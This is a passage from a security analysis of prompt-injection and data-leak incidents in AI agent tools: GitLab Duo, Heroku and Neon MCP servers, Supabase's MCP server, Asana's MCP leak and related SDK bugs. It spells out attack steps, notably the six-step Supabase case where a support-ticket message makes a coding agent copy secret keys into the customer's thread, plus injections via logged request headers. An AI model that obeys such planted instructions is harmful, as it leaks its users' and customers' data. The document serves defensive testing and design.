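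Legit Security notes that merge request addresses follow a simple pattern. This suggests that the attacker has to know or guess the private project's name, and the demonstration doesn't test how easily a stranger could do so. The researchers also argue that the same method could steal confidential issues, such as a report of an unpatched vulnerability, but they don't demonstrate this.

#### The fix and what it leaves open

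GitLab stopped rendering image or form tags that point outside gitlab.com. This closed the route the researchers had used, so their attack no longer worked by the time they published. The fix was easy because few people need an assistant's answer to load pictures from unknown servers. Atlassian has no equally easy option, since customers are supposed to read the replies to their tickets.

According to Legit Security, GitLab confirmed that it had fixed both the prompt injection and the HTML problem, but the researchers describe only the change to the display. Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* reports that the risk remains, which seems the safer conclusion. In other tests, hidden text led Duo to recommend a malicious software package, present a dangerous link as safe, and vouch for a malicious merge request. These attacks need no outgoing image because the user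 sees Duo's answers directly.

Techzine also considers the flaw fundamental and largely unrelated to Duo's use of AI. That fits the HTML bug, a familiar kind of mistake in web software, but not the way Duo follows instructions in a commit message, a problem for which web developers have no comparable standard fix.

### Heroku and Neon: attacks with few confirmed details

Tramlines claimed working attacks on both Heroku's and Neon's MCP servers. In a July 2025 Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage, a Tramlines commenter compared the Neon finding to the Supabase attack, in which a support ticket steers a database agent. Another participant cited the Heroku report and complained that nobody had cared about it. These remarks don't confirm where the outsider's text came in, how data left, or how either vendor responded. The vendors' documents show what a successful injection could use.

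Heroku's MCP server uses the user's Heroku authorization token, which the user puts in the settings of their MCP client. Its tools can list the user's applications, including those the user shares with a team or works on as a collaborator. Another tool transfers an application to a different user or team. If an agent followed an outsider's instructions to transfer an application to them, the outsider would control it and would not need to copy any records. For a tester, a change of ownership therefore counts as a way for data to leave, even if no reply contains confidential text.

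Neon offered a server that users run with an API key, a long-lived password for programs, and later added one that it hosts. The hosted server uses OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant a program access without creating such a key. Neon said when announcing it that this makes setup simpler. It also leaves fewer keys to steal. But the agent still acts for the user who granted access, and OAuth doesn't check who wrote the text in a database row.

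In the discussion on frontpage, Willison argued that an agent with read and write access to a Neon database has the whole lethal trifecta. This is true if the database contains text from strangers and the application shows them some of the database's contents, as is the case for most applications with a comment page or a help desk.

Neon tells users in the server's documentation to review every action before it runs, and describes the server as a tool for local development, not production. A developer who follows this advice exposes much less, as long as the development database holds invented data. A copy of the production database would contain the same customer records and perhaps the same planted text.

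### The four cases side by side

For Heroku and Neon, the credentials in this table come from the vendors' setup instructions.

| Product | Who wrote the instruction, and where? | Whose credential carried it out? | Who could read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | An outsider, in a support ticket | The support engineer's | The outsider, in the same ticket |
| GitLab Duo | An outsider, in code submitted to a public project | That of the user who asked Duo a question | Whoever ran the server named in the image address |
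| Heroku | Unconfirmed | The user's, as a stored token | Unconfirmed |
| Neon | Unconfirmed | The user's, through an API key or an OAuth grant | Unconfirmed |

The two confirmed exit routes leave different traces. In the Atlassian attack, the customer can find the leaked data by searching its own tickets. In the GitLab attack, the victim's browser sent the data straight to the attacker's server, so GitLab's servers did not handle the request that carried it. A tester who plants a canary record and searches only GitLab's pages would wrongly conclude that nothing had leaked. To detect this leak, the tester needs to run a server that can receive such a request or watch the browser's network traffic.

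### Why a role check at login does not help

Controlling who can use the agent would not prevent Cato's attack, because the person who signs in is a real support engineer. A company could require a second factor and confirm that each user belongs to the support team, which would stop an outsider from opening the agent and typing a request. But the engineer would rightly pass both checks, and neither one examines the identity of the outsider whose text the agent reads.

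Stricter roles can even increase the damage. If the company lets only senior engineers run the agent, fewer people can trigger a planted instruction by accident, but the agent then has those engineers' wider access.

An outsider may need an account to submit a ticket through a service portal, and in Cato's partner scenario the attacker uses a stolen one. Waizel and colleagues write that attackers could gain privileged access "without ever authenticating", which is true of the MCP server but not necessarily of the portal. Logging in to the portal only gives the attacker permission to submit a ticket, but the attack needs no other permission.

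A more useful control would give the agent less access than the employee has while it handles an outsider's text. For example, an agent that opens a customer's ticket could use an account that can read only that ticket and the company's published help pages. It could then leak very little, but it couldn't answer a question about a delayed order without help, so the company would have to decide which internal records to let the agent read despite the risk.

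### Listing what outsiders can write and what agents read

In the discussion on frontpage, a commenter named qualeed argued that the simple answer is never to show user input to an agent that can access sensitive data. This is a good rule, but a company can follow it only if it knows where user input ends up. To check for the failures in these cases, testers therefore need to list every field an outsider can write to and every agent action that reads it.

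The first list is usually longer than people expect, because it includes more than ticket descriptions and comments. In the same discussion, Willison added web analytics, which may record text that a visitor's browser sends about itself, and error logs, which may contain whatever a user typed before the crash. Tenet researchers later used both kinds of field to attack agents connected to the monitoring services Datadog and Sentry and to Cloudflare, which protects websites, SC Media reported in August 2026. In the Cloudflare case, they sent a request that its firewall blocked. Cloudflare logged the request, including a header that contained instructions, and an agent later read the log while looking for problems to fix. The instructions reached the agent even though the firewall had worked correctly, and the attacker didn't need an account or a form to send them.

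The second list has to include agents outside the department that receives the text. According to Snyk Labs' *What is the "Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click" vulnerability?* (2025), Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs showed in August 2025 how an injection through a Jira MCP server could compromise Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A company that had examined only its support desk's agent would have missed this vulnerability. Willison (2025) observed that Cursor's apparent advice, to keep untrusted content away from the agent, is hard to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text to a model.

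A tester can draft both lists from the product's forms and documentation, then check them by experiment. The tester puts a different harmless phrase in each field as an outsider, then runs each agent action as an employee and searches the tool results for the phrases. Searching only the agent's final answer could miss a phrase that the model read but left out of its summary. If a built-in assistant has no log of what it read, the tester can ask it about each phrase, although a wrong answer would not prove that the phrase was absent.

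For each match, the tester records which credential the action uses and every place its output can go, including replies, images in the answer and transfers of ownership. A match needs a full attack test if the action can reach private data and send output somewhere the outsider can see. The tester should also include old text, because an agent searching for similar cases in October may find a ticket that a customer submitted in March.

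## Supabase: a database role exempt from the access rules

In the Atlassian and GitLab cases, the agent had one user's limited rights, but Supabase's tooling gave an agent much wider access. Supabase hosts PostgreSQL (Postgres) databases. Greg Richardson of Supabase writes in *Announcing the Supabase Remote MCP Server* that the company launched an MCP server in April 2025 so that an agent in a code editor could write and run database queries for a developer. A few months later, General Analysis, an AI security company, showed how a customer could use a support ticket to make such an agent reveal secret keys. The database's rules kept customers away from the keys but did not apply to the agent.

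### Row-level security in one small table

Suppose a company keeps its support tickets in this table, `support_tickets`:

| id | customer | subject | legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bakery | Invoice has the wrong address | no |
| 2 | Boatyard | Cannot log in | no |
| 3 | Clinic | Letter from our lawyer | yes |

Postgres runs every query under a role, an identity with its own rights. It first checks whether the role has a grant, which is permission to perform an operation, such as reading, on the table. Row-level security (RLS) then determines which rows the operation can reach, using rules called policies that developers write in SQL. Supabase's *Row Level Security* likens a policy to a condition that Postgres adds to every query.

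This company has written one policy, which lets support staff read tickets whose `legal` column contains "no". When somebody on the support team runs `select * from support_tickets`, which asks for the whole table, Postgres in effect adds `where legal = 'no'`. If three roles all have a grant to read the table, they get different results from the same query:

| Role | Who uses it | Tickets returned |
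|---|---|---|
| `anon` | Visitors who have not signed in | None |
| `support` | Support staff | 1 and 2 |
| `service_role` | The company's own server programs | 1, 2 and 3 |

The `anon` role has a grant but no policy covers it, so it gets an empty result. Without the grant, Postgres would return an error before checking any policy. A real help desk would add a policy that lets customers read their own tickets. The company created the `support` role, and Supabase supplies the other two with every project.

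The service role is exempt from row-level security (RLS). According to Supabase's *Postgres Roles*, the API that applications use to reach the database bypasses the RLS policies through this role. The role is useful for programs that need to see every row, such as one that counts all the tickets each night. Supabase tells developers to use it only on their own servers.

We can write *V*(*ρ*) for the rows of a table *T* that role *ρ* can read, and *P*ρ(*t*) for the condition that the policies place on row *t*. Then

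*V*(*ρ*) = { *t* ∈ *T* : *P*ρ(*t*) } for an ordinary role, and

*V*(*ρ*) = *T* for an exempt role.

The condition is missing from the second line, so an exempt role gets the same rows however strict the policies are.

RLS also controls access to rows and doesn't track information copied from one row to another. If somebody who can read ticket 3 copies its text into a message on ticket 1, Postgres applies the rules for messages on ticket 1. The bakery can then read the clinic's letter without breaking any policy.

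### The demonstration

General Analysis's example has two help-desk tables, `support_tickets` and `support_messages`. Tansive, which makes software for running agents, explains that a third table, `integration_tokens`, holds secret keys for other services. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes who had access to what. Customers used the `anon` role, and RLS limited them to creating their own tickets and messages. Support staff used a role that could read and answer tickets but had no rights to the keys. The developer used Cursor with Supabase's MCP server, which had access to everything.

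Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the central passages of General Analysis's post. With Pomerium's details added, the attack has six steps:

1. A customer writes a ticket message addressed to the agent. It tells the agent to read `integration_tokens` and add the contents to the ticket.
2. The developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets.
3. The agent reads the tickets and their messages, including the planted one.
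4. The agent reads every row of `integration_tokens`.
5. The agent inserts those rows into `support_messages`, as a new message on the customer's ticket.
6. The customer reloads the ticket's page and reads the keys.

An outsider wrote the instruction, the agent carried it out through the developer's connection, and the outsider could read the result. Cato's attack on Atlassian follows the same pattern, but the agent in that attack could read only what a support engineer could read. In the Supabase case, the company had decided not to give its support team access to the keys, and connecting the agent exposed them to the outsider.

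The accounts disagree about who was using the agent. The passages Willison quotes describe a developer, but Tansive describes support staff using the MCP server through Cursor. The leak is the same either way, because the database role depends on the server's connection, not on the user's job. A company that gives this server to its support staff therefore gives them access that their own database role denies.

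The attacker has to know or guess that the company uses such an agent. The message also named a particular table, but a company shouldn't rely on keeping table names secret, because the server has a tool that lists all the tables. Stolen keys are worse than most stolen records, since they may let the attacker into the other services.

### Which role ran the queries

General Analysis wrote that Cursor had elevated access "via the `service_role`", and Pomerium repeated this. Judging by Supabase's documentation, the role was probably `postgres`, the database's default administrator.

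The setup instructions are one reason to think so. Archestra's *Connect Supabase to your AI assistants* reproduces an early version of them, in which the developer gives the server a personal access token. Supabase's *Management API* explains that these tokens are for the interface developers use to administer their projects. The service role belongs to the separate interface that applications use. It has its own key, which these instructions did not call for.

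Another reason is that one of the server's tools, `apply_migration`, changes the structure of the database. Supabase grants the service role privileges to read, add, change and delete rows in a new table, but not to redefine the table, so this tool probably needs a stronger role.

Supabase's web dashboard also has an SQL editor. When Supabase switched the editor in its self-hosted version to the `postgres` role, it wrote that the hosted platform had made the same change more than three years earlier. The editor and the MCP server are different programs, so this is only indirect evidence about the server.

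No document here names the database role that `execute_sql`, the tool for ordinary queries, uses. Snap's *Run sql query*, a copy of Supabase's reference page for running SQL through the management interface, describes an optional read-only setting but does not name the role used when that setting is off. I think the role is most likely `postgres`, but the evidence doesn't prove it.

Supabase's guide to RLS describes `postgres` as exempt too, so the leak would have been the same with either role. But a developer who takes General Analysis's wording literally may look for a service-role key in Cursor's settings, find none, and wrongly conclude that the agent is subject to RLS. Replacing the service-role key would not restrict the agent.

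An administrator can also do things that a role limited to reading and changing rows cannot, such as switching off RLS for a table. On many Supabase projects, the `anon` role has full privileges on each new table by default, so only RLS keeps visitors out. An injected instruction that led the agent to switch off RLS could expose the table to anyone, even if the agent copied no records.

### Two accounts of the same setup

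Supabase replied on 16 September 2025, about two months after the demonstration became widely known. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) accepts that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards can leak data, but disputes how General Analysis described the problem.

| | General Analysis | Supabase |
|---|---|---|
| Row-level security | The agent's role bypasses it | It remains "fully enforced", though the server had a "higher privilege" |
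| Leaked data | A customer can obtain secret keys through a ticket | No reported leak of any customer's data through MCP |

Both accounts of RLS can be true because it covered the customer's queries but not the agent's. It applied when the customer submitted the ticket and again when the customer reloaded the page, where it correctly allowed them to read a new message on their own ticket. Between those two moments, the agent ran its queries under an exempt role. MCP had not broken the protection, since Postgres was properly applying its rules, which let exempt roles read every row.

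But Supabase's wording would mislead a developer who took "fully enforced" to mean that the policies limited the agent. The agent would have received the same keys even if the developer had rewritten every policy. Supabase also writes that an agent may expose data "even though RLS is still applied", which is hard to defend as a description of the agent's own queries. General Analysis probably named the wrong role, but it used "bypass" in the normal way, as Supabase's documentation does when describing the service role.

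The accounts of the leak don't conflict either. General Analysis described what an attacker could do and did not claim to have found victims. The lack of reported leaks is only somewhat reassuring, because the attacker might be the only person who reads the message containing the keys, and the query that fetched them would look like the developer's own.

Supabase also clarified that it was not running the server for its customers. At that time, developers ran it themselves or used it through another company's software. However, Supabase still wrote the server and chose its default settings.

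#### The complaint about disclosure

In July 2025 a Supabase engineer wrote on Hacker News that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's process for reporting vulnerabilities and had not responded to its messages. The first replies are about whether warnings can restrain a language model, and none is from General Analysis, so this is only Supabase's account.

The engineer added that the published attacks had stopped working a few weeks earlier, after Supabase recommended read-only access in its documentation and put warnings around query results. If so, General Analysis's headline that the server "can leak your entire SQL database" was too strong for people who had updated. But the engineer called these changes mitigations, and Supabase conceded in September that they had reduced the risk without eliminating it.

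Advance notice helps most when a vendor can fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. Legit Security gave GitLab three months, and GitLab used that time to close the route through images. Supabase had no such simple fix, because developers building a database need an agent with wide access. Notice would have given Supabase time to improve its advice and default settings, which it says it had already begun to do. The early publication therefore probably did little harm. If General Analysis ignored Supabase's messages, that is harder to excuse.

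### What each remedy removes

Supabase recommends several precautions. Four of them change what the agent can reach or do, so we can test them against the six steps.

| Remedy | Effect on the attack | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Stops step 5 | The agent reads the keys and may send them out with another tool |
| Access to one project only | None, because all three tables belong to one project | Everything in that project |
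| Fewer tool groups | None, unless the developer switches off the database tools | Reading and writing through SQL |
| Development data only | Keeps the customer's ticket and the real keys away from the agent | Any real data that somebody copies into the development database |

Supabase also puts warnings around query results, has experimented with classifiers, and recommends a design called CaMeL to some developers. A later section covers the strengths and weaknesses of all three.

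#### Read-only mode

In read-only mode, Supabase runs the agent's queries as a database user that cannot write and disables the server's other tools for making changes. The agent can no longer add a message to the ticket, so the demonstration fails at step 5. Willison notes that this removes one part of the lethal trifecta, the ability to send data to the attacker.

Read-only mode leaves the agent exempt from RLS. According to Glama, a directory of MCP servers, this mode uses a database user called `supabase_read_only_user`. The script that sets up a Supabase database exempts this user from RLS and lets it read all data. Step 4 therefore still works, and the keys enter the model's context.

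From there another tool can send them out. Suppose the developer has also connected GitHub's MCP server to Cursor, and the planted message tells the agent to put the keys in a public issue. The read through Supabase's server and the write through GitHub's are both permitted. GitHub's secret scanning might detect some of the keys, but would not detect a list of customers' addresses. Cursor's own tools can also be enough, because an agent that can edit the application's files could write the keys into a file that the developer later publishes.

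Supabase acknowledges that prompt injection remains its main concern even in read-only mode, but its explanation makes it easy to overlook that other connected tools could send data out. Its September reply names the three parts of Willison's trifecta, then restates them "in technical terms" as a model that interprets language, tools the model can call by itself, and access to private data. The restatement omits the untrusted text and the way to send data out, so a developer using it as a checklist would not be prompted to check what the other tools can do.

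It also matters where the limit is enforced. Read-only mode is set in the address that the client uses to reach the server, so the credential behind the connection may still permit writing. Supabase instructs developers who register their own client to grant write access in every available scope, because the server requires it. Anyone who can edit the address can then turn writing back on. Bugs can also defeat a read-only limit, as Datadog Security Labs found in another Postgres server, covered in the section on permission checks.

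Supabase has since introduced access tokens that developers can limit to chosen projects and permissions, as the engineer had promised in July 2025. According to Supabase, a token needs the `database_read` permission, for example, to run a query through the read-only part of the management interface. A limit set in the token is harder to undo by accident than one set in an address. But `database_read` covers the whole database, so it would not have kept the agent away from the keys.

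#### One project, fewer tools

Limiting the server to one project would not have affected the demonstration, because the tickets and the keys were in the same project. The limit does help a company that keeps its help desk in one project and its payroll in another, since a planted ticket could no longer expose the payroll data. A developer who works on one application loses very little by setting the limit.

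Tool groups are too coarse to stop this attack without also blocking the developer's work. The database group includes `execute_sql`, which the developer needs to look at the tickets and the attacker needs to read the keys, so switching the group off prevents both.

Switching off the other groups is still worthwhile. The debugging group includes a tool that fetches logs, which may contain text that outsiders sent to the application. The functions group lets the agent publish small programs that Supabase runs, which could be another way to leak data. A developer who only wants help with queries needs neither group.

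#### Development data only

Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live records that customers use. This is the most complete of the four remedies. If the development database contains only invented tickets and keys, the customer's message never reaches the agent, and the agent has no real keys to reveal.

It also rules out the task in the demonstration, because the latest support tickets are production data. The developer would have to read them without the agent or use a more restricted one.

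Supabase writes in the same reply that "vibe coders", who build software mainly by prompting an AI, develop directly on production databases instead of creating separate environments. Supabase's branching feature can create a separate development database, but only on a paid plan. An agent with the branching tools can also merge changes from the development branch into production, so the separation depends on somebody checking those merges.

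A development database may contain real data, because developers sometimes copy production records into it to get realistic examples. The copy may include a planted ticket as well as private data. Keys meant for testing may also give access to a real account with another company.

#### A role with fewer rights

None of these four remedies applies the company's own access rules to the agent. If the agent had used the `support` role, it could still have read the planted message and tried to follow it, but Postgres would have blocked it from reading `integration_tokens`.

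Supabase gives similar advice about other software in its guide to database roles, which tells developers to create a new user for every service they give access to, and not to share the `postgres` password unless they trust the service absolutely. Separate users also make it easier to see which service ran which query. The MCP server did not apply this advice to the agent.

In September 2025 Supabase said it was working on an MCP server that would apply an application's existing permissions and RLS policies. It now lists a second server, which connects an application's users through the same interface as the application. The second server should suit a support team better than the main one, provided nobody configures it with the service role's key. It is less useful to a developer who needs to change the database's structure.

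Even the `support` role would not prevent every leak. In the small table above, it can read the tickets of both the bakery and the boatyard. A message planted by the bakery could therefore tell the agent to copy the boatyard's ticket into the bakery's thread. In general, the agent can leak any row *t* for which

*t* ∈ *V*(agent) and *t* ∉ *V*(reader),

if it can also write somewhere the reader will see. An ordinary role makes this set smaller. To empty it, the company would have to let the agent read only what the customer in question can read, and then the agent would often know too little to help.

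### What a new connection gets

Supabase now hosts the server itself, and a client can connect with a single address. If the developer adds no options to that address, the agent can read and change data, and it can reach every project in the organization the developer chose when logging in. All tool groups are on by default except storage, which Supabase leaves out to reduce the number of tools.

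Read-only mode and the limit to one project are both off until the developer adds them. Supabase describes them in the server's README as "Recommended by default", which is easy to misread as "on by default". Supabase also writes that the address shown in its dashboard or documentation comes with the options filled in, but that address doesn't necessarily include either restriction. Snap's *Supabase MCP Server*, a copy of the documentation under Snap's brand, shows an address that lists the tool groups but includes neither read-only mode nor a project. It does warn that all projects will be accessible if the developer selects none.

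A developer who copies the basic example from the README today gets wider access than one who copied the sample configuration Willison found in the documentation in July 2025. That sample turned on read-only mode and limited access to a single project.

### The check that would have exposed the failure

A company could have tested its policies thoroughly and still missed the problem in General Analysis's example. Supabase recommends a test file for each table to confirm that visitors (the `anon` role) and signed-in users (the `authenticated` role) can do what they should and nothing more. The agent uses neither role, so all of those tests could have passed.

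The tester should therefore begin by finding out which role the agent has, by running `select current_user` through the agent's SQL tool. Supabase gives self-hosting users the same query to confirm which role their dashboard uses, but the agent's role may be different, so the query has to go through the agent's tool. The `rolbypassrls` column in `pg_roles`, Postgres's list of roles, shows whether a role is exempt.

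Next, the tester adds a canary record, an invented key that opens nothing, to `integration_tokens` and reads the table as `anon`, as `support` and through the agent's tool. Without the canary, an empty result could just mean that the table has no rows. If the agent's tool returns the canary and a read as `support` does not, the agent can read something that the support team cannot. One run is enough, because the comparison needs no planted instruction and does not depend on the model's behavior. In mid-2025, this test would have exposed the problem in a few minutes.

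To find out whether the data can also leak, the tester has to try the whole attack. The tester first submits a ticket as a customer, asking for the contents of the table. Then, acting as a developer, they ask Cursor for the latest tickets. Finally, they return to the customer's account and look for the canary in the thread. They should also search the query log for any read of `integration_tokens` and check that RLS is still on for every table where it was on before.

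The tester should then repeat the attack in read-only mode, with all the developer's usual tools connected. The canary may now be in a GitHub issue, an e-mail or one of the application's own files, so an empty ticket thread does not mean that the setup has passed. If the canary is in none of these places but the query log shows that the agent read the table, the setup has still failed, as in the GitHub test.

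## Asana: a server that gave one customer another's data

Asana launched its MCP server in May 2025 so that customers could use assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot to look up and manage their projects. Because of a bug in the server, a user who asked an ordinary question could receive another company's data. Unlike the GitHub, Atlassian and Supabase demonstrations, this didn't require anyone to plant instructions for an agent to read.

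### From launch to restoration

UpGuard (2025), a security company, quoted parts of the notice that Asana sent to customers. IsDown's *MCP Maintenance* (2025) preserves the entries from Asana's public status page. Together they give these dates:

| Date in 2025 | What Asana did | What it posted on its status page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Launched the server | |
| 4 June | Found the bug and took the server offline | |
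| 5 June | Kept the server offline | The server is "undergoing maintenance" |
| 16 June | Notified customers whose users had used the server | Asana has found a bug and fixed it |
| 17 June | Restored the server | The server is operational |

The exposure lasted at most 34 days, from the launch to the shutdown. UpGuard writes that the bug "appears" to have been in the first release, but the passages it quotes from Asana give no start date. If a later update introduced the bug, the exposure was shorter.

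Asana says it fixed the code promptly, yet customers waited twelve days to hear that their data might have reached other companies. The bug could expose nothing more once the server was offline, so a common reason for delaying an announcement, that attackers could use the flaw before the fix is ready, hardly applies here. Asana may have needed the time to work out whom to contact. In the meantime, a customer who read about "maintenance" had no reason to check whether an assistant had returned somebody else's records.

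Asana had reset every connection to the server, so users had to reconnect manually when it came back, according to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025). Asana told customers that it wanted them to know about the problem and to control when they reconnected. This was sensible, since automatic reconnection would have put the server back in use at companies where nobody had read the notice.

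### What other customers could see

Asana told customers that the bug could have exposed information from their domain (their own area of Asana) to other users of the MCP server. According to the security company Nudge Security, that information could have included task details, project metadata, team information, comments and uploaded files.

The exposure was limited, but the accounts describe the limit confusingly. UpGuard says it covered projects, tasks and other objects within "the MCP user's permissions". This probably means the permissions of the person whose data leaked, because the person who received the data had no permissions in the other company, and so nothing would have leaked. For example, if Priya worked at an architecture firm and had connected her assistant to Asana, the bug could have exposed the projects she could open, but not a salary review that only the firm's partners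 could see.

Asana's response supports this reading. It notified companies with at least one user of the MCP server and offered them a list of the users whose data others might have read. If the server had been able to return any record in Asana, companies that had never connected an assistant would have been at risk too. The notices therefore suggest, but don't prove, that the server mixed up its users. They also suggest that a company could have limited its exposure by connecting the assistant through an account with access to only a few projects.

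Press reports put the number of customers at about 1,000, a figure that TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* attributes to a statement Asana made to the news site BleepingComputer. Asana had more than 130,000 paying customers, so this was less than 1%. The figure probably counts customers whose data *might* have leaked. UpGuard reports no indication that any user viewed another company's records, and none of these accounts gives the number of records that reached the wrong company.

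Asana also told customers that no hack or malicious activity had caused the exposure. A bug of this kind can deliver one customer's data to another without an attacker, so this doesn't settle whether data leaked. Asana asked customers to review what they had received through the server and delete anything that belonged to someone else, which suggests it could not rule out a leak.

Another customer's data can be hard to spot because an assistant may combine the results of several tool calls in one summary and leave out the company names. The reader may then not notice that one of the tasks belongs to another company. TechRadar advises users to check AI-generated summaries as well as logs, but someone may have pasted a summary into an e-mail or a report before it is checked.

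### The missing explanation

An ordinary user sent a request and could read a result that belonged to another company. The server may have fetched the data with the wrong person's credential, or it may have used the right credential and sent the result to the wrong person.

In its notice, Asana attributes the incident to a bug in its code, but the passages UpGuard quotes don't describe the bug. Asana's annual report for the year ending January 2026 calls the bug "a flaw in the implementation" of the MCP feature and gives no technical cause. That wording places the fault in Asana's software rather than the protocol.

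Adversa AI, another security company, published a fuller explanation, *Asana AI Incident*, on 25 June 2025. According to Adversa, the server cached earlier answers and reused them without rechecking which tenant was asking. Adversa also blames long-lived network connections and a failure to test simultaneous queries from different organizations.

This explanation could be true. Many servers store answers for reuse, and it fits the evidence that only users of the MCP server were at risk. But Adversa doesn't say how it learned the cause, and nothing in its account suggests it had seen Asana's code, so the explanation remains a hypothesis until Asana or someone else with access to the code confirms it.

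Adversa's account also names Spotify, Uber and Airbnb among the affected companies. This is a reason for caution, because TechRadar mentions the same three only as companies that some sources list among Asana's customers.

PointGuard AI's *Asana AI Feature Exposes Cross-Tenant Data via Logic Flaw* departs further from Asana's account. PointGuard says that reports emerged in late May, before the date Asana gives for finding the bug, and that users saw other companies' content in their AI summaries. Such summaries would prove that data had reached the wrong people. But PointGuard also wrongly expands MCP as "multi-customer processing", so it is a poor source for a claim that Asana's notice and the early reports don't support.

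A post-mortem could establish what caused the incident. UpGuard reported that Asana was preparing one and would provide it on request. Asana does not appear to have published it, so some customers may know the cause although the public doesn't.

Asana has published a post-mortem about its MCP server, but it covers a different incident. Asana (2025) explains that a Cloudflare outage on 18 November caused errors for about 100 users over three hours, because the server relied on a Cloudflare storage service. It reports no security problem. The server's use of that storage service doesn't confirm Adversa's explanation, because Asana doesn't say what it kept there or whether it used the service in May.

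Asana has since replaced the server. In its developer guide, Asana gave 11 May 2026 as the shutdown date for the first version, which it still called a beta. In the second version, users can reach only what their Asana permissions allow, and their tokens work only with the MCP server. These rules usefully limit what the server fetches for a user, but they don't guarantee that the answer goes back to the same user.

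### Two clients with the same message number

Documented bugs in other MCP software show how such a mix-up can happen. Nothing ties either of the two bugs described here to Asana.

One flaw was in the official TypeScript SDK, a code library for building MCP servers and clients. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and rates the severity at 7.1 out of 10.

Each request from a client has a number, and the server's answer repeats it so that the client can match the two. On the server, an object called a transport receives the requests and keeps a table linking each message number to a network connection. When several clients share one transport, their messages can have the same number, because the kit's clients all number their messages from 0 by default. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536* reproduces the advisory that explains the consequences.

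Suppose Priya and Tom, who works at a law firm, have assistants that use the same server. Each assistant is about to send its message number 2.

| Step | What happens | Connection listed for message 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Priya's client asks for her open tasks | Priya's |
| 2 | The server starts to collect her tasks | Priya's |
| 3 | Tom's client asks for his open tasks | Tom's |
| 4 | The server finishes Priya's list and looks up message 2 | Tom's |
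| 5 | The server sends Priya's list to Tom | Tom's |

In step 3, Tom's request overwrites Priya's entry, so her client gets no answer. Tom's client is waiting for an answer to message 2 and accepts the one meant for Priya. His assistant may then summarize an architecture firm's tasks as if they were his.

Write *n* for the number of a request, *s* for the time it arrives and *e* for the time its answer is ready. Priya's answer can go to Tom if

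*n*(Priya) = *n*(Tom) and *s*(Priya) < *s*(Tom) < *e*(Priya).

The second condition means that Tom's request arrives while the server is still working on Priya's. Slow queries therefore make the leak more likely.

Every permission check in this example can give the right result. Priya's token is valid and covers her tasks, and the server fetches them at her request. The server fails after the last check, when it sends the answer over the wrong connection. It isn't a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it doesn't use one person's authority on behalf of another.

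#### A shared server object

The advisory also covers a related fault, in which each client has its own transport but all the transports connect to one server object, which stores only the latest. If Tom connects after Priya and she then sends a request, the server may send her answer to Tom's transport, and her client times out. The server can also misdirect messages it sends while working, such as progress reports or questions for the user. These reach the wrong client only if the message numbers match; otherwise the transport reports an error. Announcements that don't belong to any request always go to the client that connected last.

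The advisory is inconsistent about final answers. One passage describes them as safe, but a more detailed one limits this to requests already in progress when the second client connects. Testers should therefore include final answers in their tests.

#### Who was at risk, and what the fix does

A server was safe if it created new instances of both objects for each request or session, or if it had only one client, such as a server a developer runs on a laptop. A developer could therefore have used the faulty code every day without seeing the bug, then exposed customers to it by putting the server online.

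Version 1.26.0 raises an error when a server reuses these objects in the ways that caused the leaks, so developers have to create separate ones. If the error appears after an upgrade, the old logs are worth checking because the previous version may have sent responses to the wrong clients.

Some developers use the kit only through other packages, such as mcp-handler. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) warns that mcp-handler accepted faulty versions of the kit until version 1.1.0, and that simultaneous requests could share "authentication context" as well as results. If a request can run under another person's identity, the bug could let someone change that person's data as well as see it.

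Docker Scout lists no known exploits and puts the probability of exploitation at 0.00011, or about one in 9,000. That score is a forecast of what attackers will do, so it is a poor guide to a leak that two ordinary users can cause by asking questions at the same moment.

### One user's credential for everyone

The other bug was in GitHub's MCP server, which could use one person's credential while handling another person's request. NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.22.0 up to the fix in 1.1.2. The bug affects servers that several people use over HTTP with lockdown mode on. According to GitHub, this setting limits public-repository content to what people with push access wrote.

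Lockdown mode keeps GitHub's answers about repositories and authors in a cache, a store of earlier results for reuse. The cache also holds a client object, which contains the credential for new lookups. According to GitHub's advisory, which Docker Scout reproduces, the mix-up happens as follows:

1. Ana is the first person to use the server after it starts. The server creates the cache and stores a client with Ana's token in it.
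2. Ben makes a request, and the server creates a client with Ben's token.
3. The server finds that a cache already exists. It uses that one and silently discards Ben's client.
4. Lockdown mode asks GitHub about Ben's repository with Ana's token.

The same happens to every later user until someone restarts the server.

#### The effect on lockdown mode

The cache records Ana as the current user, even when Ben is making the request. Because lockdown mode exempts the current user's own content from its checks, it can treat Ana's content as safe for everybody. If Ana has no push access to Ben's public repository but has opened an issue there, Ben's agent may receive that issue as though Ben had written it. Ben's own issues lose this exemption, although they may still pass because he has push access.

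Lockdown mode can also look up only what Ana's token can access. It normally lets a private repository's contents through, but if Ana can't see Ben's private repository, the lookup can't confirm that it is private. Ben's agent may then lose access to his colleagues' issues. According to the advisory, wrong visibility or access data can also let an outsider's text reach the model, though the advisory doesn't walk through an example. The clearest way for that to happen is through Ana's own issues.

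If Ana's token expires or she revokes it, the lookups fail for everyone. The advisory describes this as "breaking lockdown protection", which could mean that the server returns errors and withholds the content, which is a nuisance, or that it shows the agent unfiltered text, which is dangerous. The first seems more likely because the check returns an error rather than an approval, but a tester should confirm it.

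Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) lists unauthorized access to cached data among the possible effects. This goes further than the advisory, which describes wrong filtering decisions. Ben may lose protection from people who plant instructions in his repository, but the advisory doesn't show him receiving Ana's private files.

The proof in the advisory is a short program that creates clients for two users, requests the cache for each, and gets the same object both times. This shows that the users share a cache, but it doesn't show an outsider's issue getting past the filter. GitLab's advisory database rates the severity as medium (6.0) and the attack complexity as high.

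### Why ordinary tests can pass

In both bugs, the server stored something that belonged to one user without recording whose it was. Let *f*(*q*, *u*) be the correct answer to request *q* from user *u*. If the server stores the answer under *q* alone and Ana asks first, Ben receives

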